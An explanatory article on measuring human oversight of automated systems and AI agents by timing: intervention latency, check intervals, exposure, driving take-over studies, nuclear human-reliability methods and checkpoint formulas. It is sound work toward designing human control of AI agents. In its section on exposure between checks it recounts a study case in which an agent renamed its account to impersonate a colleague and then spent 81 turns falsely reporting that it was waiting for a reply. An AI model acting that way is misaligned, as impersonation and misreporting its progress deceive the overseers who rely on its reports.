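# Rating human oversight by decision speed and the time between human checks

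## What is being rated when oversight is rated by time?

Human oversight means having people watch an automated system and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Lawmakers rely on it heavily. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Most descriptions of oversight cover who watches and what powers that person has. A rating by time covers only whether the person can act before the harm happens.

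Stock-trading programs, air-defence guns and, more recently, AI agents all raise this problem. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money. According to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, there is no consensus on a definition, but agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. A language model does the planning. The software around it, which Zhu and Cai (2026) call the harness in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, supplies the tools, memory and permissions. Zhu and Cai judge the model and harness together because even a brilliant model can't change anything without permissions, and broad credentials let a weak one change a great deal. The harness also largely determines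 how quickly one action follows another and where the agent has to pause for a person.

An action is one step that an automated system takes in the world, such as a tool call, an order on an exchange or a shot. It is the unit for counting decisions. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, which IMDA uses as a case study, reading a file, editing a file, running a command and fetching a web page are all separate actions. By default the agent reads files freely and needs approval for the other three. The unit is crude because it doesn't reflect how much each action matters, so a command that lists a folder counts the same as one that deletes a database.

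### In, on and out of the loop

People usually sort oversight by where the person stands relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. In *The End of the Loop*, a US Army lawyer's case for dropping the phrase, DiNapoli (2026) cites a 1965 NASA review that divided control systems into only two kinds, those with a human in the loop and those without. In 2012, Human Rights Watch set out the now familiar three kinds for weapons, which also apply easily enough to ordinary life.

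- Human in the loop: the system waits, and acts only after a person approves. A banking app that prepares a transfer and holds it until the customer taps "confirm" works this way.
- Human on the loop: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, has the example of a car that parks itself while the driver looks on and pauses it to let a group of preschoolers pass.
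- Human out of the loop: the system acts by itself and nobody is in a position to stop it in time. Anti-lock brakes release and grip the wheel many times in a single stop, and no driver could veto one release.

Whether a person is "in the loop" or "on the loop" depends on what the loop includes. DiNapoli gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. The driver is in the loop if it covers all of driving, including switching the device on and off, but on the loop if it covers only the control of speed and distance. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), call the definition that regulators tend to use misleading, and want the law to regulate the whole system of people and machines. Other writers have redrawn the categories. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a human "over the loop",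 who sets objectives and reviews aggregate results. IMDA distinguishes four levels of involvement, and Anderson and Fort, in *Human Where?* (2022), propose another scale that starts from ethics.

DiNapoli's more serious complaint is that the labels set no minimum for what the person contributes. A sleeping operator is as much "in the loop" as an alert one. He points to C-RAM, a US Army gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target but typically has little time before the gun fires, and a former operator described the job as close to the limit of what people can react to. Some critics would say this person is out of the loop altogether. On the definitions above they may well be right, because "on" and "out of" the loop differ only in whether the person can stop the system in time, which can be measured.

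### The steps of an intervention

Suppose an agent pays invoices for a small firm and begins to pay some of them twice. Before the bookkeeper can stop it, five things have to happen:

1. A sign appears. The ledger shows a second payment to the same supplier.
2. The sign reaches her, through an alert or because she happens to open the ledger.
3. She understands it, which includes ruling out that the supplier really did send two bills.
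4. She decides to halt the agent.
5. Her command takes effect. This may come well after her click, if the agent finishes its current batch first.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe much the same sequence as a control loop in which overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Stopping the agent is only one way to end this sequence. Herrmann distinguishes intervention from an emergency stop. When the driver of the self-parking car intervenes, she can pause it, steer for a while herself, or tell it to keep further from a tree, and the automation then resumes.

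Intervention latency is the time from the first sign to the moment a person's command takes effect. It is the sum of the waits between the five events:

latency = time to reach the person + time to understand + time to decide + time to take effect

The middle terms depend on the person and the task, while the outer two depend mostly on the equipment. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* lists network lag and slow human thinking among the delays that make remote supervision riskier.

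The intervention window is the time from the first sign to the moment after which nobody can prevent or undo the harm. If the bank will recall a payment for a day, the bookkeeper has a day to act. Otherwise, her window closes when the money leaves. The time margin is the window divided by the latency, and a margin below 1 means the person intervenes too late.

Nuclear engineers have long made this comparison. *NUREG-1852*, a 2007 guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), covers plant staff who must work valves and switches by hand during a fire. Its "available time" runs from the cue for an action to the adverse consequences if nobody takes it, which is the same as the intervention window. The guide compares this with "diagnosis time", for working out what is needed and deciding to do it, and "implementation time", which includes fetching equipment, walking to the right place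 and checking that the action worked. Nuclear analysts often subtract the time needed from the time available, whereas the time margin is a ratio of the two. In one reactor study on the NRC website, the margin is the number of minutes left over. A ratio is more useful for comparing fields, since ten spare seconds are plenty for a two-second task and almost nothing for an hour-long one.

The NRC guide distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. One success in three attempts shows that an action is feasible, but reliability requires different crews to succeed repeatedly under somewhat varying conditions. A time margin slightly above 1 in a single drill is therefore weak evidence of reliability. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* measures time from the reactor trip and separately counts the delay before any cue appears. If a problem stays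 invisible for most of its course, staff have little time to respond, however fast they are.

The bookkeeper may not be watching all the time, so her latency also depends on the spacing of checks. A checkpoint is a moment when a person reviews what the system has done or is about to do, and can change it. Unsupervised duration is the time a system runs between two checkpoints. If she reads the ledger only at five in the afternoon and has no alerts, she will not see a sign that appears at nine in the morning until eight hours later. Those eight hours count toward her latency even if she then acts within seconds.

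Spaced checks are becoming normal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk and reversibility. By definition, a checkpoint must let the person change what the agent does. Zhu and Cai observe that consulting a person after an irreversible act is "notification rather than control".

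The last two measures describe the machine. Decision tempo is the number of actions a system takes per unit of time. Exposure is the number of actions, or the possible loss, that can accumulate before a person's intervention takes effect. For a system that acts at a steady rate, exposure is roughly the tempo multiplied by the latency, plus anything that went wrong before the first sign of a problem.

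### One button, two speeds

In this example, the bookkeeper is at her desk with a stop button and needs 20 seconds to halt the agent after the first sign of trouble. Every payment is now a mistake that costs the firm $50 and can't be reversed. The firm can absorb a loss of up to $5,000. The figures below count from the first sign of trouble.

| | One payment an hour | 100 payments a second |
|---|---|---|
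| Intervention latency | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Exposure in actions | at most 1 | 2,000 |
| Exposure in money | at most $50 | $100,000 |
| Intervention window (until losses reach $5,000) | about 100 hours | 1 second |
| Time margin | about 18,000 | 0.05 |

Both columns have a human on the loop with a working stop button. In the left column, she could be away for a weekend and still press it in time. In the right column, the firm passes its limit before she finishes reading the alert, so a better button would barely help.

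If a human reviewer in the loop had to keep up with an agent making 100 requests a second, she would have ten milliseconds for each. Either the agent slows to her pace and loses the speed that made it attractive, or she approves requests without reading them. This second outcome is known as approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without examining them once there have been many. IMDA advises organisations to track how long reviewers take, because very short response times may be a symptom of approval fatigue.

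Changing the machine's side of the ratio does help. If the firm caps the agent at five payments a second, losses take 20 seconds to reach $5,000 and the time margin rises to exactly 1. The firm can instead install a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts activity when it crosses a measured limit, say $1,000 in ten seconds. The breaker handles the first, fast response, and the bookkeeper then works out what happened.

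### What an overseer needs besides time

An overseer who has hours to decide can still be ineffective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the most careful account of why. It treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and derives four conditions for an effective overseer.

Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that the organisation ignores by default. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not necessarily everything, to recognise the risk and know what would reduce it. Self-control means being able to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which exhaustion or boredom can prevent. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving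 vehicles whose work is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system may meet the other three conditions and use that position to do harm.

Time is not on this list, but it affects whether the conditions are met. With only a few seconds to react to a warning, the overseer may not learn enough to judge it, which weakens epistemic access. If the override is available for only a split second, the overseer loses causal power too. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make time a separate requirement, alongside usable evidence, authority and a means of changing the outcome. The two accounts differ mainly in how they classify time. In both, time is necessary but not sufficient for stopping a harm that is under way.

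A short window does not always prevent effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues count a worker who hits the stop button milliseconds before a factory robot would injure a colleague as exercising real control. The danger in that case is unmistakable, and stopping the robot takes one movement. A duplicate payment among thousands of legitimate ones is much harder to recognise, and 20 seconds may be far too little time.

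*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) restates an old finding about automation, that the more capable the system, the harder it is for a person to intervene reliably. It adds that overseeing wears down the abilities it requires. A time margin that is generous on paper can shrink in practice after months in which nothing went wrong, because the overseer has become slower to understand what she sees.

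A fair objection to rating oversight by time is that the rating looks at the moment of operation, while people shape a system long before that, when they design and test it. DiNapoli makes the same criticism of the human-in-the-loop approach. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that the law may then make a scapegoat of the person. Gaube and colleagues also describe slower layers of oversight, in which developers study results over days or weeks and retrain the system to prevent future harm. A latency of a week may be perfectly good for that work. The time margin applies to real-time oversight, where someone is supposed to stop a particular harm immediately.

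### Is there an accepted scale?

There appears to be no time threshold for rating human oversight of AI systems. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. Gaube and colleagues' documentation template has a field for how often monitoring occurs, with continuous, scheduled and conditional as examples, but sets no thresholds. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), an ISO/IEC technical specification, says in its introduction that control should ideally pass "within reasonable time" to the person who intervenes, but that phrase sets no numerical limit.

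Some figures that look like ratings of oversight measure other things. Researchers often report an AI model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a human. Zhu and Cai caution that this is not how long an agent can safely be left alone. A survey of 86 deployed agent systems, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), counts the steps agents take before a person intervenes, but it describes current practice rather than setting a standard.

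The nearest thing to a proper scale again comes from nuclear power. An older report on the NRC website describes an American Nuclear Society working group that used operators' response times to decide which safety actions a plant could leave to a person and which it had to automate. The group knew its data were inadequate but wrote interim criteria because designers and regulators needed something to work with. By 1994 there was an American national standard on time response criteria for operators' safety actions. Anyone who wants an equivalent for AI agents has to assemble it from precedents like this one and from fields where machines became faster than their supervisors earlier, above all electronic trading and air defence.

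## How much time does a person need to notice, understand and stop a problem?

The best measurements come from partly automated cars, whose drivers sometimes have to take back control. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the driver may read or watch a film until an alert, usually a chime or a vibration, signals that they need to take over. Take-over time runs from that alert, or from when the hazard appears if there is no alert, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

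This covers only part of the intervention latency. Timing starts once a sign is in front of the driver, so it leaves out any delay before the car detects a problem.

### Taking back the wheel

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average take-over times, one for each group and condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

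Much of that range comes from differences in what the experimenters asked people to do. In one study, people took 0.87 seconds to brake at a bright red stop sign. At the other extreme, the car gave a 60-second countdown and drivers took about 20 seconds to take over. Take-over time therefore depends on both how fast people can act and how fast they think they need to. It averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency.

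Takeover time also depends on what the driver was doing beforehand. When Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study, holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds on average, while watching something on a fixed screen added 0.29. Closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, although few studies tested this. People were a second faster the second time they took over than the first.

These times are averages, and a safety rule has to work for slow people too. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual times could have been much longer than the means and that collisions are the outliers. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for response times, one in twenty would have needed nearly 8 seconds or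 more.

Almost all of the studies used driving simulators, and only five used real cars. Results from the road can be quite different. Four manufacturers reported 1,143 take-overs, which took about 1.1 seconds on average. The 2.72-second figure should therefore not be treated as fixed.

### Reacting is quicker than understanding

A driver with both hands on the wheel may still not understand what is happening. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, distinguishes two events that researchers often treat as one. Motor readiness is the first visible sign that the driver has returned to the driving task, such as hands on the wheel. Conscious control starts with the first deliberate input, which experimenters usually detect when the wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. Two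 studies in the review found that the time to motor readiness hardly changes between situations, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex.

Distraction can worsen a person's driving after they take over from an automated system, even when it does not delay the take-over. TinyFish, a company newsletter about AI agents, describes a simulator study of 79 people in which reading or watching video did not delay drivers in returning their hands to the wheel, compared with watching the road. The distracted drivers then strayed 8 to 9 centimetres further from the centre of the lane. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a 2024 study, measures how long driving takes to stabilise after a take-over, on the grounds that reaction time alone is not enough to judge how well the person is coping.

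Liang and colleagues examined ten studies that had recommended a time budget for automated cars, meaning the time from the take-over request to the point where the automation can no longer cope. Take-over took 2.65 seconds on average, which left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. The recommended budget was therefore a little over three times the take-over time, or a time margin of roughly 3.

The six-second buffer is the difference between two numbers, and it depends on which budgets the experimenters tried. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the real requirement might be longer. The review did not measure how long people need to recover after reacting, although some readers, including TinyFish, have interpreted the six seconds that way. Better evidence comes from an experiment in the same review that compared buffers of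 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds. Four seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below the researchers' limit.

According to Liang and colleagues, outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond the take-over time, but get worse if it becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues found no agreed measure of a good take-over, so they describe this pattern without identifying the best time budget.

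### Why watching is harder than doing

According to Herrmann, someone parking a car by hand checks and corrects its course every 100 to 500 milliseconds. This keeps the driver aware of the situation without extra effort. When the car parks itself, the driver has nothing to do but must make a deliberate effort to stay aware.

People are bad at watching for rare events. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by radar operators missing targets. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps for two hours and had to report its rare double steps. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Lisanne Bainbridge drew on this research in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about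 half an hour on a display where very little happens.

Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including stepping in when the automation fails. But an operator who rarely runs the process by hand loses the skill to do so and has no recent sense of what state it is in. Researchers call this being "out of the loop". Unlike in the human-out-of-the-loop category, the person has the power to intervene but has lost track of the process.

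Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 by giving people navigation decisions with varying amounts of automated help, then making the help fail. After the failure, those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide. As in the driving studies, they had perceived the information about as well as the others but understood less of what it meant.

The US National Transportation Safety Board summarised the research on "automation complacency", or inadequate monitoring of an automated system, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators and researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation crashes, simulated industrial plants and the grounding of a passenger ship. People detect failures less well when failures are rare, so an overseer's record on a system that often failed is a poor guide to how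 quickly she will catch the next failure in a more reliable version.

Overseers' skills may also fade. TinyFish cites an observational study of four endoscopy centres in which doctors' detection of adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had worked regularly with AI assistance. Observational studies can't rule out other causes, but Bainbridge would have predicted a fall. Some overseers also don't fully understand their job. A review for the UK Department for Transport by Cretch, Spray and colleagues (2026) found that drivers using level 2 systems had a limited understanding of their responsibilities.

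### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by an automated system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the employee.

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
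|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle; still predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Sees an object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
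| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency; holds off braking for one second and gives no alert | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Starts to steer |
| 0 | Impact at about 39 mph | Has not yet braked |

The software detected an object more than five seconds before impact. It didn't detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before, largely because it discarded the object's previous movements each time it reclassified it. Uber's engineers had also made the car wait a second before any hard braking, because they worried about false alarms. They relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies during that second.

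The operator's only real chance of stopping in time was to see the pedestrian herself. To stop short of the pedestrian, she had to brake fully about two seconds before impact, and the alert came almost two seconds after that. Even if the software had alerted her the instant it detected the emergency, she would have had only 1.2 seconds, less than half the average take-over time.

The NTSB thought an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. A driver had 3.5 seconds from when the radar first detected the pedestrian, or 1.9 seconds from when the car left a curve and the pedestrian came into a driver's normal field of view. At level 2, where drivers are supposed to be watching, the average take-over time in the 129-study analysis is 2.14 seconds. That gives a time margin between 0.9 and 1.6, which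 is small even for an attentive driver. The actual operator began to steer 5.58 seconds after the first detection, so her margin was about 0.6.

The operator had reacted normally earlier in the trip. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. Her failure was in monitoring the road, because she spent 34% of the driving time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds, while a video streamed on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause but also blamed Uber's management. The company had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely looked at the camera footage that would have shown her using the phone.

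Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off to avoid interference between the radars. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided a collision in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to get across. In the other three, it would have cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. A distracted human could have done almost nothing in those 1.4 seconds. Uber later restored Volvo's system, put a second operator back in the car and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds.

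### How nuclear safety turns time into an error rate

Car researchers mostly ask whether a person has enough time, while nuclear analysts estimate the probability that the person will fail. One widely used method is SPAR-H, which Gertman, Blackman and colleagues set out for the US nuclear regulator in NUREG/CR-6883 (2005). It starts from an assumed error rate of 1 in 100 for diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for action (the response itself). The analyst then multiplies each rate by eight factors, including stress, training, written procedures and available time.

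These are the multipliers for available time when a reactor is running at power:

| Time available for diagnosis | Time available for action | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | Inadequate | Failure is certain |
| About two-thirds of nominal | About equal to the time required | 10 |
| Nominal | Somewhat more than required | 1 |
| One to two times nominal, and over 30 minutes | At least 5 times the time required | 0.1 |
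| More than twice nominal, and over 30 minutes | At least 50 times the time required | 0.01 |

Suppose a crew has to recognise that a pump has failed and start a backup. With nominal time for both steps and all other factors normal, the chance of failure is 0.01 for the diagnosis and 0.001 for the action. These add up to 0.011, or about one failure in 90 attempts. If the crew has barely enough time for either step, each chance is multiplied by 10, giving 0.1 and 0.01. The total is then 0.11, or about one failure in nine attempts.

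In the table's action column, a time margin of exactly 1 carries a tenfold penalty, so the method rates having just enough time as poor. Diagnosis accounts for ten-elevenths of the risk in the example, so giving the crew a faster switch would barely improve their odds.

The numbers are less precise than they look. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, traced the origins of the multipliers because the method's source documents did not clearly explain them. Many came from an older handbook of human error rates, and expert judgement filled the gaps. Relying on the difference between 0.11 and, say, 0.08 would be unwise. The fixed categories also hide variation between crews. The NRC has since developed IDHEAS, which models uncertainty about time. This is an improvement because the slowest people can be much slower than average.

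Two other nuclear documents deal with the same problem without calculating a probability. Under NUREG-1852, the guide on manual actions during a fire, plants should show in a drill that staff can complete the action with time to spare. The spare time has to cover whatever the drill could not reproduce, such as smoke or a slower crew.

ANSI/ANS-58.8, the American standard on operators' response times, is stricter. It sets minimum times that a designer must allow before counting on an operator to perform a safety action. If the plant would need the action sooner, the designer has to automate it. The minimums apply even when a crew can act faster, so designers aren't tempted to rely on exceptionally fast responses.

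### Do these times apply to people overseeing AI agents?

There seem to be no comparable measurements for people who oversee AI agents. The times in seconds from the driving studies are a poor substitute, and they probably underestimate how long overseers need.

An agent's overseer may need more time to notice and understand a problem than people who know roughly what to expect. Participants in a take-over experiment generally know that the car may hand back control, and the remedy is nearly always to brake or steer. Familiarity alone makes their response a second faster. Plant operators rehearse particular emergencies, and weapons crews under extreme time pressure at least know what kind of threat to expect. An agent's overseer may be writing an email when she gets a kind of alert she has never seen. To understand it, she may need to read a long log and work out what the agent was trying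 to do. If she also has a queue of requests to approve, approval fatigue will slow her recognition further.

SPAR-H gives a rough idea of how much written procedures matter. When there is no written procedure, it multiplies the basic diagnosis error rate of 0.01 by 50, which gives 0.5. The overseer would therefore misread the problem about half the time, even with nominal time and no unusual stress. Nobody has validated the method for oversight of AI agents, so the figure shouldn't be quoted as an error rate for that work. But it suggests that a firm could gain more from writing procedures for likely failures than from making its alerts a few seconds faster.

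The number of agents a person supervises also matters. A driver has only one car to watch, but Herrmann expects people to deal with many automated processes at once, and thinks they will have neither the capacity nor the time to supervise each one continuously.

Overseeing an agent is easier than driving in one respect, because many agents can be paused with little harm, while a driver can't freeze the traffic to work out what is happening. The overseer can stop the agent first and understand the problem later, so only the few seconds needed to react have to fit within the intervention window. This works for an agent that sorts documents, but less well for one that is halfway through moving a company's database, where a sudden stop might itself do damage.

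People are also less willing to stop a system when stopping it is disruptive. Uber delayed its car's braking because false alarms were a nuisance, and a manager whose agents keep halting for no good reason may well tell staff to confirm there is a problem before they press the button. The time staff need to understand the problem, which could be minutes or hours, would then also count against the time available to stop it.

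A firm could measure both times for itself. TinyFish suggests specifying the human overseer as engineers would specify any other component, including how quickly she can respond given what she was doing beforehand. In a drill, the firm could introduce a fault without warning during ordinary work, then separately record when she pauses the agent and when she can correctly explain what went wrong. The firm also needs to decide in advance whether the agent should wait, continue with fewer permissions, or go back to the last confirmed state if she never responds.

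## How often should a person check, and how many decisions can pass in between?

Few people can watch an agent all day, so somebody has to decide how often to check it. The right frequency depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, how fast it acts, how much effort a check takes and whether anyone can undo the damage.

### How errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each action wrong with probability p. It gets n actions in a row right with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one error is:

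1 − (1 − p)^n

If each action has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 100 actions is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. That chance passes 50% at the 69th action.

This assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't change the chance of the next. But in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that language models made more mistakes when the text they were working from already contained their earlier ones. The researchers had given the models the plan and the knowledge for a long task, so the models only had to carry it out. Larger models had the same problem, although letting a model reason before it answered reduced it. If p is the error rate of a run with no mistakes so far, the 63% still holds, because it concerns only the first error. But more errors will follow the first than the formula implies.

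The error rate may also change as a task goes on. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent's chance of failing in the next minute is constant, however long it has been working. (Minutes are measured by how long a human would take to do the task.) In 2026 he concluded instead that the chance probably falls over time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the data can't show this, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of an agent's tasks carry a 1% risk per action and half carry 5%. The average risk starts at 3%. After 50 actions, most of the hard tasks have failed, and the average among the remaining tasks is about 1.5%, although the risk within each task never changed. A firm that relaxed its checks halfway through every task because of such an average could be making a mistake.

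The formula doesn't account for errors that get fixed along the way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* illustrates the effect of recovery with made-up numbers. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of going wrong, and a run that has gone wrong has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a run that has gone wrong also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive.

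Agents don't reliably recover on their own. In the same study, an AI model annotated 95 failed runs of teams of agents. The fault typically entered about a fifth of the way through, and the visible symptom came much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because all of these runs failed, they don't show how often agents recover. But they suggest an overseer who waits for an obvious symptom will usually have missed most of the run.

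### How many actions fit between two checks

Exposure, counted in actions, is at most:

action rate × (check interval + latency)

Suppose an agent takes 10 actions a minute. The bookkeeper checks it every 30 minutes and needs 5 minutes from opening the log to stopping the agent. Those 5 minutes are the latency, which here excludes the wait for the next check. An error just after a check can run for 35 minutes, so the exposure is up to 350 actions. If errors start at random moments, the average wait is 15 minutes and the average exposure is 200 actions.

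| Change to the example | Maximum exposure in actions |
|---|---|
| None | 350 |
| Latency falls to 2.5 minutes | 325 |
| Checks every 10 minutes | 150 |
| Someone watches continuously | 50 |
| Agent pauses as each check begins | 300 |
| Agent speeds up to 100 actions a minute | 3,500 |

When checks are far apart, a faster response barely reduces the number of decisions that can pass before a person intervenes. Once someone is watching all the time, response time is the only delay left, so only a faster response or a slower agent can bring that number below 50.

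Pausing the agent during a check removes the latency term. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if an agent keeps acting while it waits for a decision, the rejection may arrive after other work already depends on the rejected step.

A firm can also trigger checks by the number of actions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a system that uses both time and a count, with a review after 10 tool calls or 5 minutes of execution. The agent does this review itself, so it isn't a human check, but the same rule would work for people. If checks depend only on time and the agent becomes ten times faster, ten times as many actions pass between them. Triggering checks by count prevents this, but a person then has to check ten times as often.

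The exposure formula assumes that the check finds the error. If the bookkeeper misses it once, the agent keeps acting for another 30 minutes and the maximum rises from 350 actions to 650.

Even a low exposure can include the few actions that do the damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes, and only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent. Those two did all the damage, but a check after ten minutes would have found an agent that appeared to be waiting for a colleague.

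### The cheapest interval when work can be redone

Frequent checks waste the reviewer's time, while rare ones waste the work done after an error. Computer engineers met this trade-off decades ago. Their "checkpoint" is a saved copy of a program's state, from which the program can restart after a crash. In 1974, Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, complained that operators were spacing these copies by rules of thumb with no real justification. He derived a formula for the interval that loses the least time:

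interval = √(2 × cost of a checkpoint × mean time between errors)

His example was an IBM mainframe that failed every 14.72 hours on average and needed 15 seconds to save its state. The best interval between saves was 21 minutes. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), people have used the formula for fifty years.

A person's check can replace the saved copy in this calculation. If a check takes 5 minutes and the agent makes an error every 10 hours (600 minutes), the best interval is √(2 × 5 × 600), or about 77 minutes. This interval balances the time spent on checks, which is 5 minutes per interval, against the work lost to errors. An error loses half an interval of work on average, because it is equally likely to happen at any point between two checks.

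| Check every | Time spent checking | Time spent redoing work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 16.7% | 2.5% | 19.2% |
| 60 minutes | 8.3% | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| 77 minutes | 6.5% | 6.4% | 12.9% |
| 120 minutes | 4.2% | 10.0% | 14.2% |
| 240 minutes | 2.1% | 20.0% | 22.1% |

The two costs are equal at the best interval. Their total changes little for intervals between one and two hours, so a rough estimate of the error rate is enough.

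Several of Young's assumptions don't fit human reviewers well. He could add the time spent on checks to the time lost to failures because both were computer time, but a reviewer's minute usually costs more than an agent's. If it costs four times as much, the best interval doubles to about 155 minutes. The formula also assumes that the time between errors is much longer than a check. An agent that takes 10 actions a minute and gets 1% of them wrong makes an error every 10 minutes on average. The formula then gives a 5-minute check every 10 minutes, in which case the firm should probably fix the agent or do the work by hand.

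Young assumed that a failure is noticed at once, as when a program crashes, but a wrong payment may sit in the ledger until somebody checks. If the bookkeeper can find where things went wrong, she redoes only the work after that point, and the formula still holds. If she can't, she has to redo everything since the last check, which doubles the loss per error and shortens the best interval to √(5 × 600), about 55 minutes.

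Hidden errors can also spoil the saved copies. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* that slow detection leaves Young's interval unchanged as long as the computer keeps every copy and can tell when the error began. With limited storage, however, all the copies may contain the error by the time anyone notices. A firm that keeps only its last five hourly backups can't restore a correct ledger at 4 p.m. if the error began at 9 a.m. Aupy and colleagues propose choosing an acceptable risk of losing every clean copy, then spacing the copies far enough apart to meet it. A firm therefore has to consider how far back its backups reach as well as how often someone reviews the work.

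### When nobody can undo the harm

Young's formula measures the harm from an error as the time spent redoing work. That is reasonable for a report or a spreadsheet, but not for a leaked medical record, because rework cannot make the record private again.

We can adjust the formula for harm that grows steadily until someone steps in. If each minute of an undetected error is as bad as having to redo 100 minutes of work, the best interval shrinks by a factor of 10, the square root of 100, from 77 minutes to about 8. But when a single action does all the harm, checking afterward is too late, however short the interval, so a person has to approve the action before it happens.

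Between these cases, a firm can start from the exposure it is willing to accept and work backwards:

longest interval = acceptable number of actions ÷ action rate − latency

At 10 actions a minute with a 5-minute latency, the 77-minute interval allows up to 820 actions. If the firm can accept only 100, it has to check every 5 minutes, whatever interval Young's formula gives. If it can accept only 40, the calculated interval is minus one minute, which means no schedule of checks can meet the limit. The firm then has to slow the agent, shorten the latency or install a circuit breaker. Where mistakes can hurt people outside the firm, it seems better to start from the number of actions the firm can accept than from the cheapest interval.

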